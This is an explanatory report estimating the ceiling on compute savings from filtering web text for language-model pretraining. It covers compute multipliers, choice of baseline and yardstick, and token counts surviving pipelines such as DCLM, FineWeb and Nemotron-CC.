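# How much compute can be saved by filtering existing web text: estimating the ceiling

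## From web crawl to training data, and why a ceiling is suspected

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a unit of text equal to roughly three quarters of an English word. The model learns to do this mainly in pretraining, the long first stage of training, when it processes billions or trillions of tokens. As it does, a training algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Most of those tokens come from web pages. Web pages supply 76 percent of the tokens in the pretraining mix for Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, according to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025). Academic PDFs and code make up most of the rest.

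Web text varies enormously in usefulness, and developers usually discard most of it before training. They have become better at choosing what to keep, and a model trained on well-chosen text needs less computation to reach a given level of performance. It is still unclear how much computation better filtering can save when the supply of text stays fixed.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations, the single additions and multiplications a chip performs. For a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens, the total is close to

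C ≈ 6ND

because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training algorithm works out the correction. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, a public benchmark for comparing training datasets, used one setting with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens. The formula gives 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, or about 3,700 hours on a single H100 chip. The 138 billion is 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to be nearly compute-optimal: it gives close to the lowest error for the compute spent. Developers often go well past that ratio and overtrain a smaller model, since a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. One full pass of training over a dataset is an epoch, and a developer who wants more tokens than the dataset holds has to run several.

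The usual measure of error is held-out loss, the model's average error in predicting text it did not train on. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its error on that token is −ln p. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) put the loss of a model that guesses at random at about 10.8, equivalent to choosing blindly among about 50,000 tokens. Their best model trained on unfiltered web text reached 3.37, equivalent to choosing blindly among about 29.

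Loss falls predictably as compute grows, and a scaling law is a curve fitted to that trend. A simple form is L(C) = E + kC⁻ᵃ, where E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and k and a are constants estimated from a series of training runs. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes the effect of better data as a shift of this curve to the left, so that the same performance takes less compute. The compute multiplier is the size of that shift. If a model needs 6 × 10²¹ operations to reach some loss on the baseline data and 2 × 10²¹ on the better data, the multiplier is 3. The two curves need not be parallel, so a multiplier measured with small models may not hold for large ones. The ceiling is therefore the largest compute multiplier that any selection from a fixed pool of text could give, over a stated baseline and at a stated training budget.

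### One page through the pipeline

Most open datasets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. A page enters the archive only if Common Crawl's crawler visits it. The crawler obeys site owners' instructions for robots and, according to Common Crawl, chooses addresses partly by how close they are to the heavily linked core of the web. An obscure page, such as a hobbyist's guide to mending a punctured bicycle tyre, may therefore never get in. The September 2026 crawl holds 2.17 billion pages, according to Common Crawl, but most addresses in a new crawl have been visited before. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that 479 million of that crawl's roughly 2.1 billion pages had addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Combining years of crawls therefore produces a great many copies.

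The archive stores the tyre guide as HTML, the code behind the page. An extraction program strips out the markup, the menu and, ideally, the adverts. The raw pool is all the text extracted from a fixed crawl, before any quality filter. The choice of extractor affects how well a model trained on the text performs. Li, Fang and colleagues applied the same filtering rules to the output of different extractors and trained models on the results. On a 22-task average where guessing scores 0 and perfection 100, the models scored 24.1 and 24.5 with two specialised extractors and 20.7 with Common Crawl's ready-made text. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports a similar pattern on its own benchmarks, where models scored above 44 percent with each of three specialised extractors and 40.6 percent with the ready-made text.

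The next step is to filter the documents with simple rules and language identification. Olmo 3 started from 252.6 billion documents in 104 crawls. A blocklist of web addresses removed about 1 percent of them, length limits about 40 percent, a check for too many symbols 22 percent, and a check for internal repetition another 12.5 percent. Another common rule requires at least two occurrences of everyday English words such as "the" and "with". The tyre guide would pass all of these. A small classifier then estimated the language of each document, and Olmo 3 kept those rated as English. These steps left 38.7 billion documents, about 15 percent of the original number, and cost roughly $11,300 in computing.

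The Olmo 3 team ran the language check late because it is slow, and it removed only 2.4 percent of the original documents. Mohri and colleagues applied an English filter on its own to raw text, and it removed 72 percent of the tokens. One figure counts documents and the other tokens, but the order of the steps probably explains much of the gap, since the earlier rules would already have removed many foreign-language pages. The share that a single step removes is therefore a poor guide to how much that step matters.

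Deduplication, the removal of exact or near copies of documents, shrinks the pool further. Exact matching took the Olmo 3 pool from 38.7 to 12.8 billion documents. The team then compared compact fingerprints of the texts to find near copies, such as the same article under a different site header, which left 9.8 billion documents. If three other sites had copied the tyre guide, one version would remain. A last pass cut long passages repeated across the collection, which removed 14 percent of the remaining text but hardly any whole documents.

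The final step is usually a trained classifier that scores each document for quality. For *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues trained one on about 400,000 examples. Half were model answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and half were ordinary web pages that had passed the earlier rules. The classifier uses only individual words and pairs of adjacent words to score documents. The team kept the top-scoring 10 percent. A friendly explanation of how to patch an inner tube has a good chance of being kept, while a terse workshop manual with the same information might be discarded.

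Only some of these steps select documents. Others change the text, and many developers now add a step in which a language model writes new text.

| Step | What happens to the tyre guide | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Loses its menu, adverts and markup | Alters |
| Address, length, symbol, repetition and language rules | Stays or goes as a whole | Selects |
| Line removal | Loses stock phrases such as "read more..." | Alters |
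| Exact and near deduplication | Survives as one copy | Selects |
| Removal of recurring passages | Loses boilerplate shared with other pages | Alters |
| Quality classifier | Stays or goes according to its score | Selects |
| Synthetic rewriting | Gives rise to a new text, for example a set of questions and answers | Creates |

The ceiling covers only the steps that select data. *DataComp-LM* makes a similar distinction. Its filtering track allows only methods that choose training data from a given pool, while a separate mixing track lets entrants add other sources and synthesise documents.

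Data selection can combine several gains, which Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Selection Pays for Itself*, separate into those from removing redundant text, preferring higher-quality text, and preferring text that resembles a particular target task. A filter's retention rate, the share of the raw pool's tokens that it keeps, does not show which of these gains it produced. Selection also uses compute. In a hypothetical example from Luo and colleagues, a developer with 100 units of compute who uses 20 to choose the data has 80 left for training, and training on a random sample with the full 100 may then give better results.

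### The argument for a low ceiling

The suspicion that selection has little left to give rests on four premises.

1. **The pool is finite.** The median estimates in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) are 130 trillion tokens for Common Crawl and 510 trillion for the indexed web, with a wide margin of error on the second.
2. **Strict filters already keep only a few percent.** Mohri and colleagues rebuilt the full *DataComp-LM* pipeline on a sample of raw text and measured a retention rate of 2.1 percent.
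3. **Repeated text loses value.** A second reading of a page teaches a model less than a fresh page of the same quality would. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work by Niklas Muennighoff and others, who found diminishing returns after about four epochs.
4. **The easy gains come first.** Spam, error pages and shopping carts are simple to recognise, and removing them helps a great deal. Telling a good explanation from a slightly better one is harder and should help less.

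A stricter filter raises the average quality of the text but shrinks the supply, while a larger training budget requires more tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens. The *DataComp-LM* dataset holds 3.8 trillion, so the developer would have to train on it for more than five epochs, and a filter that kept half as much text would double that number. At some point the harm from repetition cancels the gain in quality, and a looser filter is better for that budget.

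The last premise has less evidence than the others. Beren Millidge, who argues in *most algorithmic progress is data progress* that better data explains much of what people credit to better algorithms, thinks the easy improvements from data might slow. This is a practitioner's judgement, and he doesn't measure how returns shrink. The four premises together also aren't enough to put a number on the ceiling. A pool of text can be finite and heavily filtered and still allow a tenfold saving, if the earlier filtering was bad enough.

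### The case that filters discard useful text

Critics of current filters argue that they choose pages badly. A classifier that scores pairs of words measures how closely a page resembles a set of examples, and cannot check whether the page is true, original or informative. The choice of examples makes a large difference. Li, Fang and colleagues raised their benchmark average from 35.7 to 41.0 by using instruction answers and Reddit explanations instead of Wikipedia articles as examples of good text, with retention at the classifier stage fixed at 10 percent. They also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for identifying good training data.

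*Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of waste. The team ran the same web pages through three extraction programs and applied identical filters to each output. Of the pages that survived, 61 percent survived with only one of the three programs. Whether a page counted as good depended heavily on how a program had handled its layout. Pooling the survivors gave up to 71 percent more tokens at about the same benchmark scores, or up to 58 percent more after further deduplication. The pooled data also did better than a similar quantity obtained by loosening the filter on one extractor's output. The difference was less than a point, which is about the size of the random variation between training runs that the team saw at a smaller scale.

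Mohri and colleagues go further and suggest that with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. They trained models on a sample of 670 million raw tokens and on five filtered versions of it. For models of 330 million parameters and up, the unfiltered sample beat all five after many epochs. From a series of larger experiments, they estimate that the whole *DataComp-LM* pool of 240 trillion tokens could overtake a rule-filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations. That is more than a hundred million times the compute of the 6.9-billion-parameter run described above.

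These objections have opposite implications for the ceiling. If a better classifier could find good pages among the rejects, the ceiling is higher than present filters suggest. But if a large model can learn what is useful from the raw pool without filtering, selection saves less compute as budgets grow, and the ceiling measured against unfiltered text falls towards 1, the point at which filtering saves nothing.

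### What depends on the answer

Forecasts of AI progress often assume that the compute needed for a given capability will keep falling at a steady yearly rate. The essay from Epoch AI gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, and calls it plausible that most of this comes from better data. If filtering has a ceiling, its contribution cannot continue at a steady rate. Suppose that better filtering had cut the compute requirement twelvefold over six years, or about 1.5 times a year. Five more years at that rate would bring a further eightfold saving. But if filtering could save only another factor of two, the same rate would reach that limit in less than two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* likewise argues that optimisations for a particular hardware set-up or model size cannot sustain exponential progress, because they always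 have a ceiling.

The ceiling matters most in the debate over a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research without needing more hardware. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* concedes that such a loop relies on improving data quality, and that today's methods get that quality from existing human data. Filtering relies entirely on existing data because it adds nothing new. If the ceiling on filtering is low, developers could still improve data in other ways. Commenters on Millidge's essay point out that developers no longer depend on what the web contains, because they now pay experts and use models to produce new training material.

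## Choosing the baseline and yardstick for a compute multiplier

To find a compute multiplier, a researcher trains models of increasing size on each of two datasets and plots performance against training compute. A horizontal line at some chosen level of performance meets the curve for the better data at compute C_new and the curve for the baseline data at C_base. The multiplier is the ratio

M = C_base / C_new

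On a logarithmic compute axis, log M is the horizontal distance between the two curves.

That distance can change from one part of the graph to another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function f(C) such that training with the better method on C/f(C) operations matches training with the older method on C operations. A quoted multiplier is the value of this function at one budget. The paper compares training algorithms, but the definition also works for datasets. The multiplier then depends on which data serves as the baseline, how the researcher measures performance, and how much compute the runs use.

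### Turning a gap in loss into a multiplier

Many data experiments train two models with the same compute and find that the one with better data ends with slightly lower loss. A compute multiplier compares the compute needed to reach the same loss, so converting the difference in loss into a multiplier requires the slope of the curve of loss against compute.

Take the scaling law L(C) = E + kC⁻ᵃ. The term kC⁻ᵃ is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. Suppose that better data cuts it by a fraction d. To match that with the baseline data, a developer has to multiply compute by M until the reducible loss has fallen by the same fraction, so M⁻ᵃ = 1 − d, and

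M = (1 − d)^(−1/a)

With an exponent a of 0.05, a 2 percent cut in reducible loss gives a compute multiplier of 0.98⁻²⁰, or about 1.50. With an exponent of 0.15, the same cut gives about 1.14. Both exponents are illustrative assumptions. When the curve is flatter, each extra operation reduces loss by less, so it takes a lot more compute to match even a small improvement in loss.

| Cut in reducible loss | M if a = 0.05 | M if a = 0.10 | M if a = 0.15 |
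|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| 2% | 1.50 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| 5% | 2.79 | 1.67 | 1.41 |
| 10% | 8.23 | 2.87 | 2.02 |

The same arithmetic magnifies errors. If a is 0.05, a 1 percent error in the reducible loss shifts the multiplier by about 22 percent, which can be larger than the filter's effect.

It is also easy to mistakenly put the percentage cut in total loss into the formula, which requires the percentage cut in reducible loss. Suppose the baseline model has a loss of 3.0 and E is 1.9, the value that Gundlach and colleagues subtract before fitting their curves. The reducible loss is then 1.1. A 2 percent cut in total loss is 0.06, or 5.5 percent of the reducible loss. With an exponent of 0.05, the multiplier is about 3.1, twice what the formula gives for a 2 percent cut in reducible loss.

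E has to be estimated by fitting, and different fits give different values. For modest gains, we can estimate the multiplier without E by measuring how much the baseline loss falls when compute doubles, which takes only a second baseline run. In the example it falls by about 0.037, so a gap of 0.06 is worth 1.6 doublings, or a factor of about 3. Both methods assume that the two datasets share the same E and exponent. If better data changes the exponent, the multiplier changes with compute and no single figure describes it.

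### The baseline

The baseline for a filtering multiplier could be the raw pool, a crawl lightly cleaned with simple rules, or a dataset that is already strictly filtered. The table below uses made-up numbers to show how much the choice matters.

| Training data | Compute needed for the same score | Ceiling over this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 12 | 8 |
| Rule-cleaned crawl | 4 | 2.7 |
| Strictly filtered set | 2 | 1.3 |
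| Best possible selection | 1.5 | 1 |

Claims that selection can save a factor of 8 or a factor of 1.3 would both be correct here. The steps multiply to the total (3 × 2 × 1.33 = 8) because every row refers to the same score and each filter builds on the one before.

Multipliers measured separately against the same baseline do not combine this way. When Gundlach and colleagues tested several changes to a training recipe one at a time, the product of the individual gains was 21.7, but the changes together gave only 7.9. Filters probably overlap in the same way. A repetition rule and a quality classifier may both remove the same spam page, and multiplying their separate gains would count that removal twice.

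When the yardstick is in English, a rule-cleaned crawl in one language is a more informative baseline than the raw pool, and one that a developer might plausibly train on. Most raw text is in other languages, as Mohri and colleagues found when they filtered for English. A multiplier over the raw pool therefore includes whatever a model gains on English tests by not training on Turkish or Japanese, which has little to do with the quality of the text.

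Published comparisons often have baselines that fit none of these descriptions. The essay *pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a 12-fold gain from data between 2019 and 2025. Its 2019 baseline is OpenWebText, a deduplicated and filtered set of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, so people had in effect already screened it. The 2025 corpus, UltraFineWeb, draws on much broader crawls, so part of the gain comes from collecting and extracting more text. The 12-fold figure is a fair measure of progress in public datasets, but not of the compute saved by selecting from a fixed pool.

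OpenWebText is also small, at about 9 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ operations needs about 5.8 billion tokens, which fits within a single epoch. A run of 10²¹ operations needs about 58 billion, or more than six epochs. That much repetition would hurt the baseline, so the multiplier could rise even if the newer data were no better. If the baseline dataset is small enough, performance may level off below the target, and then the multiplier has no finite value.

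### The compute budget

A compute multiplier can vary widely with the budget. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM at two loss thresholds. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5, which takes more compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with the same pattern, an innovation with a multiplier of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵.

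Multipliers can also shrink as models grow. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025), models could look up documents from the pretraining data while answering questions. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of models without lookup on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, and used it to estimate how many times as much pretraining compute those models would need to match the gain from lookup. This multiplier rose at first, then fell to 2.88 at the largest scale.

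If a benchmark's scores follow an S-shaped curve as compute increases, the curve is almost flat near random guessing and near a perfect score. In those regions, a tiny change in score corresponds to a huge change in compute, so the benchmark can only be used to estimate a multiplier in the range where scores rise clearly with compute.

"At a budget of 10²¹" is also ambiguous. If a run of 10²¹ operations on filtered data matches a run of 3 × 10²¹ on the baseline, the multiplier is 3, but either figure could be the stated budget. The budget of the filtered-data run is more useful to a developer deciding how to use a fixed amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues instead index their function by the compute of the older method. When the curves are parallel, the choice of budget doesn't change the multiplier.

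Developers can also divide the same total compute differently between parameters and tokens. Under C ≈ 6ND, raising the number of tokens per parameter a hundredfold at fixed compute means training on ten times as many tokens. A strict filter that leaves enough text for a compute-optimal run may leave far too little for an overtrained run that uses the same compute.

### Loss needs a common text

Held-out loss is easy to measure and falls smoothly as training compute increases, so it is an attractive yardstick. But every model has to be tested on the same held-out text. Researchers often set aside part of each training dataset for testing instead, and those losses can't be used to rank the datasets.

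Imagine a filter that keeps only cookie notices. A model that trains on them will predict unseen cookie notices almost perfectly, and its loss on its own kind of text will be close to zero, though it has learned almost nothing. A set of mathematical proofs would give a much higher loss and a more useful model. The expected loss on text from a distribution P splits into two parts:

loss = H(P) + KL(P ‖ model)

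H(P) is the entropy, the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove. The KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions are from the true distribution, P. A filter changes P, so it changes the entropy as well as the model, and a lower loss may only mean that the remaining text is more predictable.

With a fixed test set the entropy is the same for every model. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, can still distort the comparison, because a model that reads longer tokens has more to predict at each step. Bits per byte corrects for this:

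bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

Suppose one model has a loss of 3.0 nats per token with tokens that average 4 bytes, and another has a loss of 3.3 nats per token with tokens that average 4.8 bytes. Their losses are 1.08 and 0.99 bits per byte, so the model with the higher loss per token is the better predictor.

OpenAI has measured 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a common text, a held-out dataset from its codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to use this kind of measure to compare their models with one another's. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength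 after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on development.

Loss is hard to use for comparing filters because the result depends on the choice of test text. A test set of code would favour whichever filter kept the most code, and a test set of encyclopedia articles would favour filters that kept encyclopedic prose. *pretraining progress is mostly data* uses a benchmark average as its yardstick instead of loss, because the training datasets differ.

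### Benchmarks and the text that resembles them

A benchmark score also depends on a particular body of text, namely the questions. The average in *pretraining progress is mostly data* combines ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, in English. On this average, the Pile, a diverse collection from 22 sources that include medical papers, code and court opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText. The essay suggests that little of what a model learns from such sources helps it answer questions like these. A filter that removed every court opinion would lower this average only slightly, and might raise it.

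Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The Data-Quality Illusion*, tested whether a quality classifier improves benchmark scores by making the training data more like good text. They used RedPajama-V2, a web dataset of 32 trillion tokens, and several small reference sets that researchers treat as high quality, including model-written answers to instructions (OpenOrca) and scientific blogs and papers (KnowledgePile). For each reference set, they trained a classifier to tell its documents from ordinary web documents. They then kept the top-scoring fraction of the web data, always enough to train without repeating any text, and trained 350-million-parameter models on it. They measured the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, and their loss on the reference set.

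As the filter became stricter, accuracy generally rose, while loss on the reference set fell at first and then rose. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered data. ARC-Easy itself was the only reference set that didn't show this pattern. The filters therefore improved benchmark scores without bringing the training data closer to the text it was meant to resemble.

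This happens because a classifier ranks a document by the ratio between its probability under the reference set and its probability under the web data, so a document scores well partly by being unlike the web. An informal science blog post may belong to the reference set and still score badly because it resembles many other web pages. When the team divided KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score, stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the top part and sharply raised it on the bottom part. The top-scoring parts were also the closest to ARC-Easy in subject and style.

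Importance sampling, an alternative to the classifier, tries to reproduce the reference distribution. With OpenOrca as the reference, it gave lower loss on the reference set than the classifier did, but worse benchmark accuracy. Which method appears to save compute therefore depends on whether the yardstick is reference-set loss or benchmark accuracy.

Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the classifier's score behaves like a general measure of quality. For comparison, they made a series of datasets by shuffling the tokens in a varying share of the documents. Models trained on the cleaner versions mostly did better, even on damaged text, than models trained on damaged text, as expected if cleaner data makes learning easier. Datasets ranked by the classifier showed no such pattern. The team concludes that the score is closer to a measure of style or subject. One OpenOrca classifier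 had learned to treat short documents as good. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that rewriting text in the style of Wikipedia reversed the decision of a widely used educational-quality classifier in about 7 percent of cases.

The main experiments used small models and relied mostly on one benchmark, and the team did not calculate a compute multiplier. The experiments show that the choice of yardstick can change the sign of a result, but they don't show how often this happens with large models.

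### The case for benchmarks

Developers want capable models, and a benchmark tests capability more directly than loss does. Average loss weights every token equally, so a model that gets worse at predicting advertising copy, usernames and page footers has a higher loss on web text, even though users won't mind. On this view, the rise in loss that Nait Saada and colleagues observed isn't a defect in the filter. Reference sets also contain poor documents, and the loss rose most on the documents that looked most like ordinary web text.

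Another of their experiments supports this. They used a classifier to build a reference set large enough to train on directly, then used a second classifier, with that set as its standard of quality, to select the top 1 percent of the web data. Training on the selected data gave 53.8 percent accuracy, against 50.1 percent for training on the reference set. If the reference set were the right standard, nothing should have beaten it. The title of a later version of the paper, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, reflects the team's view that filters help mainly by removing bad text.

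This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the evidence that the benchmark is the better measure is itself a benchmark score. That evidence deserves more weight if the benchmark is broad. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real use, but guesses that the distortion is modest because models generalise to some extent. That is less reassuring for a single set of school science questions than for a wide range of tasks.

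Loss is an incomplete yardstick too. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with equal pretraining loss, scores on a broad capability index still rise over time, at 52 percent of the pace of the best open models. Much of that rise probably comes from training after pretraining, so it is weak evidence about filters, but it does show that equal loss does not guarantee equal ability in the finished model.

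A broad benchmark average is the better main yardstick for a filtering ceiling, with bits per byte on several fixed texts as a check. If benchmark scores rise while the model gets worse at predicting legal prose, fiction and conversation, the filter has saved compute on the tested tasks by making the model worse at others. A narrow benchmark will tend to give a higher ceiling than a broad one, because a filter can discard more text when the model has less to learn.

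### What a stated multiplier must specify

Multipliers often circulate without these details. Idahl, in *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, cites efficiency gains of "6-9x" in an abstract that argues for spending at least 80 percent of development compute on data. The abstract gives no baseline, measure or budget for the figure, which also covers synthetic text, something no filter can supply. A multiplier for filtering is usable if it comes with the following:

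- **Baseline:** the dataset, the filtering it has already had, and whether both datasets come from the same pool.
- **Measure:** the benchmarks, or the fixed text on which the researchers computed loss.
- **Budget:** the compute of the run on the better data, with its tokens per parameter and number of epochs.
- **Other changes:** any difference in model design, tokenizer, text extraction or synthetic data.
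- **Method:** whether the matching point lies within the measured runs or beyond them, and the margin of error.
- **Selection cost:** whether the total includes the compute spent on choosing the data.

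## Counting the text that survives filtering

A filter can save compute at a given budget only if it leaves enough text for the run. The best-documented count comes from *DataComp-LM* (DCLM). Its raw pool holds 240 trillion tokens in about 200 billion documents, from all of Common Crawl's archives before 2023. DCLM-Baseline, the strictly filtered dataset built from this pool, holds 3.8 trillion tokens.

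### From 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion

The DCLM pipeline removes most of the text with simple rules before it runs the quality classifier. The rules are modelled on those of RefinedWeb, an earlier web dataset. When Mohri and colleagues applied them to a sample of 670 million raw tokens, 13 percent survived. The same share of the full pool would be about 31 trillion tokens. Deduplication and the quality classifier then reduce the total to 3.8 trillion, or about one in eight of those 31 trillion.

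Mohri and colleagues also tried some of the rules one at a time. The English filter alone kept 28.2 percent of the tokens, a rule against internal repetition kept 45.3 percent, and the requirement for everyday English words kept 50.4 percent. If these three rules acted independently, they would keep only about 6 percent. The full set, which includes several more rules, kept twice that, so the rules must often reject the same pages. A page in Korean, for instance, fails the English filter and also contains few English words.

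Much of the loss comes from removing non-English text. The rules kept about 46 percent of the sample's English text, and the whole pipeline kept about 7 percent of it. That is still a strict filter, but the 2 percent retention rate understates how much of the English web is useful.

### Why the retention rate varies

Estimates of the share of text that the DCLM pipeline keeps vary by a factor of about five:

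| What is counted | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Unique tokens, full pool | about 0.5% |
| Documents, full pool | 1.5% |
| Tokens, full pool | 1.6% |
| Tokens, sample of 670 million | 2.1% |
| Tokens, samples of 1.6 to 15.7 trillion | 2.4–2.5% |

Mohri and colleagues give "~1%" in their introduction, which is probably a loose rounding. The highest figures come from Li and colleagues' comparison of text extractors. They ran the pipeline on three of DCLM's sampled pools, kept the top 11 percent of documents at the classifier stage, and obtained 39, 193 and 386 billion tokens with resiliparse, DCLM's usual extractor.

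Counting documents instead of tokens changes little here, because the surviving documents are about as long on average as those in the pool. Deduplication probably matters more, because a program can only recognise a page as a copy if another copy is in the same sample. If a page appears ten times in the full pool, deduplicating the whole pool would keep one copy in ten, but a random sample of 1 percent would rarely contain two copies, so deduplication would remove almost nothing. Mohri and colleagues' sample is about 1/360,000 of the pool. Applying its 2.1 percent survival rate to the full pool would predict 5 trillion tokens, well above the real figure.

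The tokenizer can have a similar effect. A tokenizer designed mainly for English breaks Thai or Arabic into many short tokens, which inflates the raw pool's token count but hardly changes the filtered set's. If 72 percent of the pool's tokens were in other languages and a multilingual tokenizer cut their number by a third, the pool would shrink by about a quarter. A retention rate of 1.6 percent would then become 2.1 percent, although the filter kept the same pages. Mohri and colleagues counted with their own tokenizer, which may explain part of the gap.

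The lowest figure in the table accounts for duplicates that remain in DCLM-Baseline. NVIDIA's web dataset, Nemotron-CC, has 4.4 trillion unique original tokens. NVIDIA says this is four times as many as DCLM has, which implies about 1.1 trillion for DCLM-Baseline. The 1.6 percent figure is right for the size of the released dataset, but the lowest figure is better for estimating how much distinct text it contains.

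### Other open datasets

Hugging Face's FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens from 96 web crawls. It is this large partly because Hugging Face removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. When the company tried removing duplicates across all the crawls, only about 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on that text did hardly better than models trained on text with no deduplication. In one old crawl, the text this process kept was worse than the text it removed. Pages that appear in many crawls may be better than average, so a count of unique text can understate how much good text there is.

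Two stricter datasets start from FineWeb. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that a classifier rates as educational. Ultra-FineWeb uses a word-based classifier trained on example documents that had been tested in short training runs.

*Nemotron-CC* (2024) filters less strictly than DCLM. It lists 99 crawls from 2013 to 2024 as its source. NVIDIA combined several classifiers that favour different kinds of page, and did not apply the simple filtering rules to documents the classifiers rated highly. It found that this raised the yield without reducing accuracy.

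For *Olmo 3*, the address, length, symbol and repetition rules removed about 76 percent of the documents. Further rules and the language check reduced the remainder to the 15 percent described earlier. This is close to the 13 percent that Mohri and colleagues measured, though they counted tokens rather than documents.

| Dataset | Starting pool | Tokens kept | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 240 trillion tokens | 3.8 trillion | Rules, deduplication, top 10% by classifier |
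| FineWeb | 96 crawls | 15 trillion | Rules, deduplication within each crawl |
| FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb | 1.3 trillion | Classifier for educational value |
| Ultra-FineWeb | FineWeb, for its English part | About 1 trillion in English | Classifier with tested examples |
| Nemotron-CC | 99 crawls | 4.4 trillion original, 1.9 trillion synthetic | Several classifiers, deduplication across crawls |
| Olmo 3 pretraining pool | 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls, plus other sources | 9 trillion, including PDFs and code | Rules, deduplication across crawls |

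These totals are for different stages of filtering. Olmo 3's 9 trillion tokens are a cleaned pool from which its team drew a training mix of about 6 trillion. About 4.5 trillion tokens of that mix are web text, including some repeats. NVIDIA sorts its web text into quality bands. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on one of its later models, the company trained on only the medium, medium-high and high bands.

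Writing new text can also increase the total. NVIDIA added more than 2.5 trillion tokens to its web data for that model. A language model produced 2.1 trillion of these by rephrasing documents from the medium-high band. The remaining tokens, roughly 0.4 trillion, came from everything else, including translations and three newer crawls. NVIDIA also found that its quality classifiers had given high scores to some uninformative translated documents, such as adverts and everyday conversations.

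*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) gives a broader count of openly available data. Marin, an open project to train language models, gathered 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. Deduplication across all the datasets removed 2.13 trillion tokens, and a search for benchmark answers removed another 0.014 trillion, leaving about 23 trillion. The total includes code and comes mostly from a handful of labs.

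The number of tokens limits the size of a run that reads each one only once. With 20 tokens per parameter, a model that trains on D tokens has D/20 parameters, so the formula C ≈ 6ND becomes

C ≈ 0.3D²

DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens are enough for a compute-optimal run of about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, but only an estimated 1.1 trillion of them are unique, which is enough for less than a tenth of that compute. The compute for such a run grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a filter that keeps half as much text reduces the largest single-pass run by a factor of four.

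Overtraining uses up the text at a smaller compute budget. The Olmo 3 team trained its 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 170 per parameter. That run took only about 10²⁴ operations, but it used more tokens than DCLM-Baseline contains.

### How much public text exists

*Will we run out of data?* by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues gives median estimates of 130 trillion tokens for Common Crawl and 510 trillion for the indexed web. The ranges are wide, from 100 to 260 trillion for Common Crawl and from 130 to 2,100 trillion for the indexed web. DCLM's 240 trillion is near the top of the Common Crawl range. Mohri and colleagues cite the same research for their figure of 200 to 500 trillion tokens on the internet.

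Villalobos and colleagues also estimate an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for the benefit of training on text more than once. Because of the adjustment for repetition, this figure can't be compared directly with the size of a filtered dataset, which includes no such adjustment.

In 2022, the team expected developers to run out of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024, it revised this estimate and expected models to use the full stock between 2026 and 2032, partly because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be as useful as curated sources such as books. Better filtering can therefore raise the estimated supply of usable text even if the web stays the same.

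New pages add to the supply slowly. Common Crawl says its archive has over 300 billion pages. At the DCLM pool's average of 1,200 tokens per document, that would be about 360 trillion tokens, many of them copies. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.20 billion pages, of which 767.9 million had addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. These new addresses would provide about 0.9 trillion raw tokens. Monthly crawls like this one would add about 11 trillion tokens a year, or 5 percent of the DCLM pool, and a filter as strict as DCLM's would keep less than 0.2 trillion of them. These estimates leave out new text at old addresses, so the supply grows somewhat faster than this.

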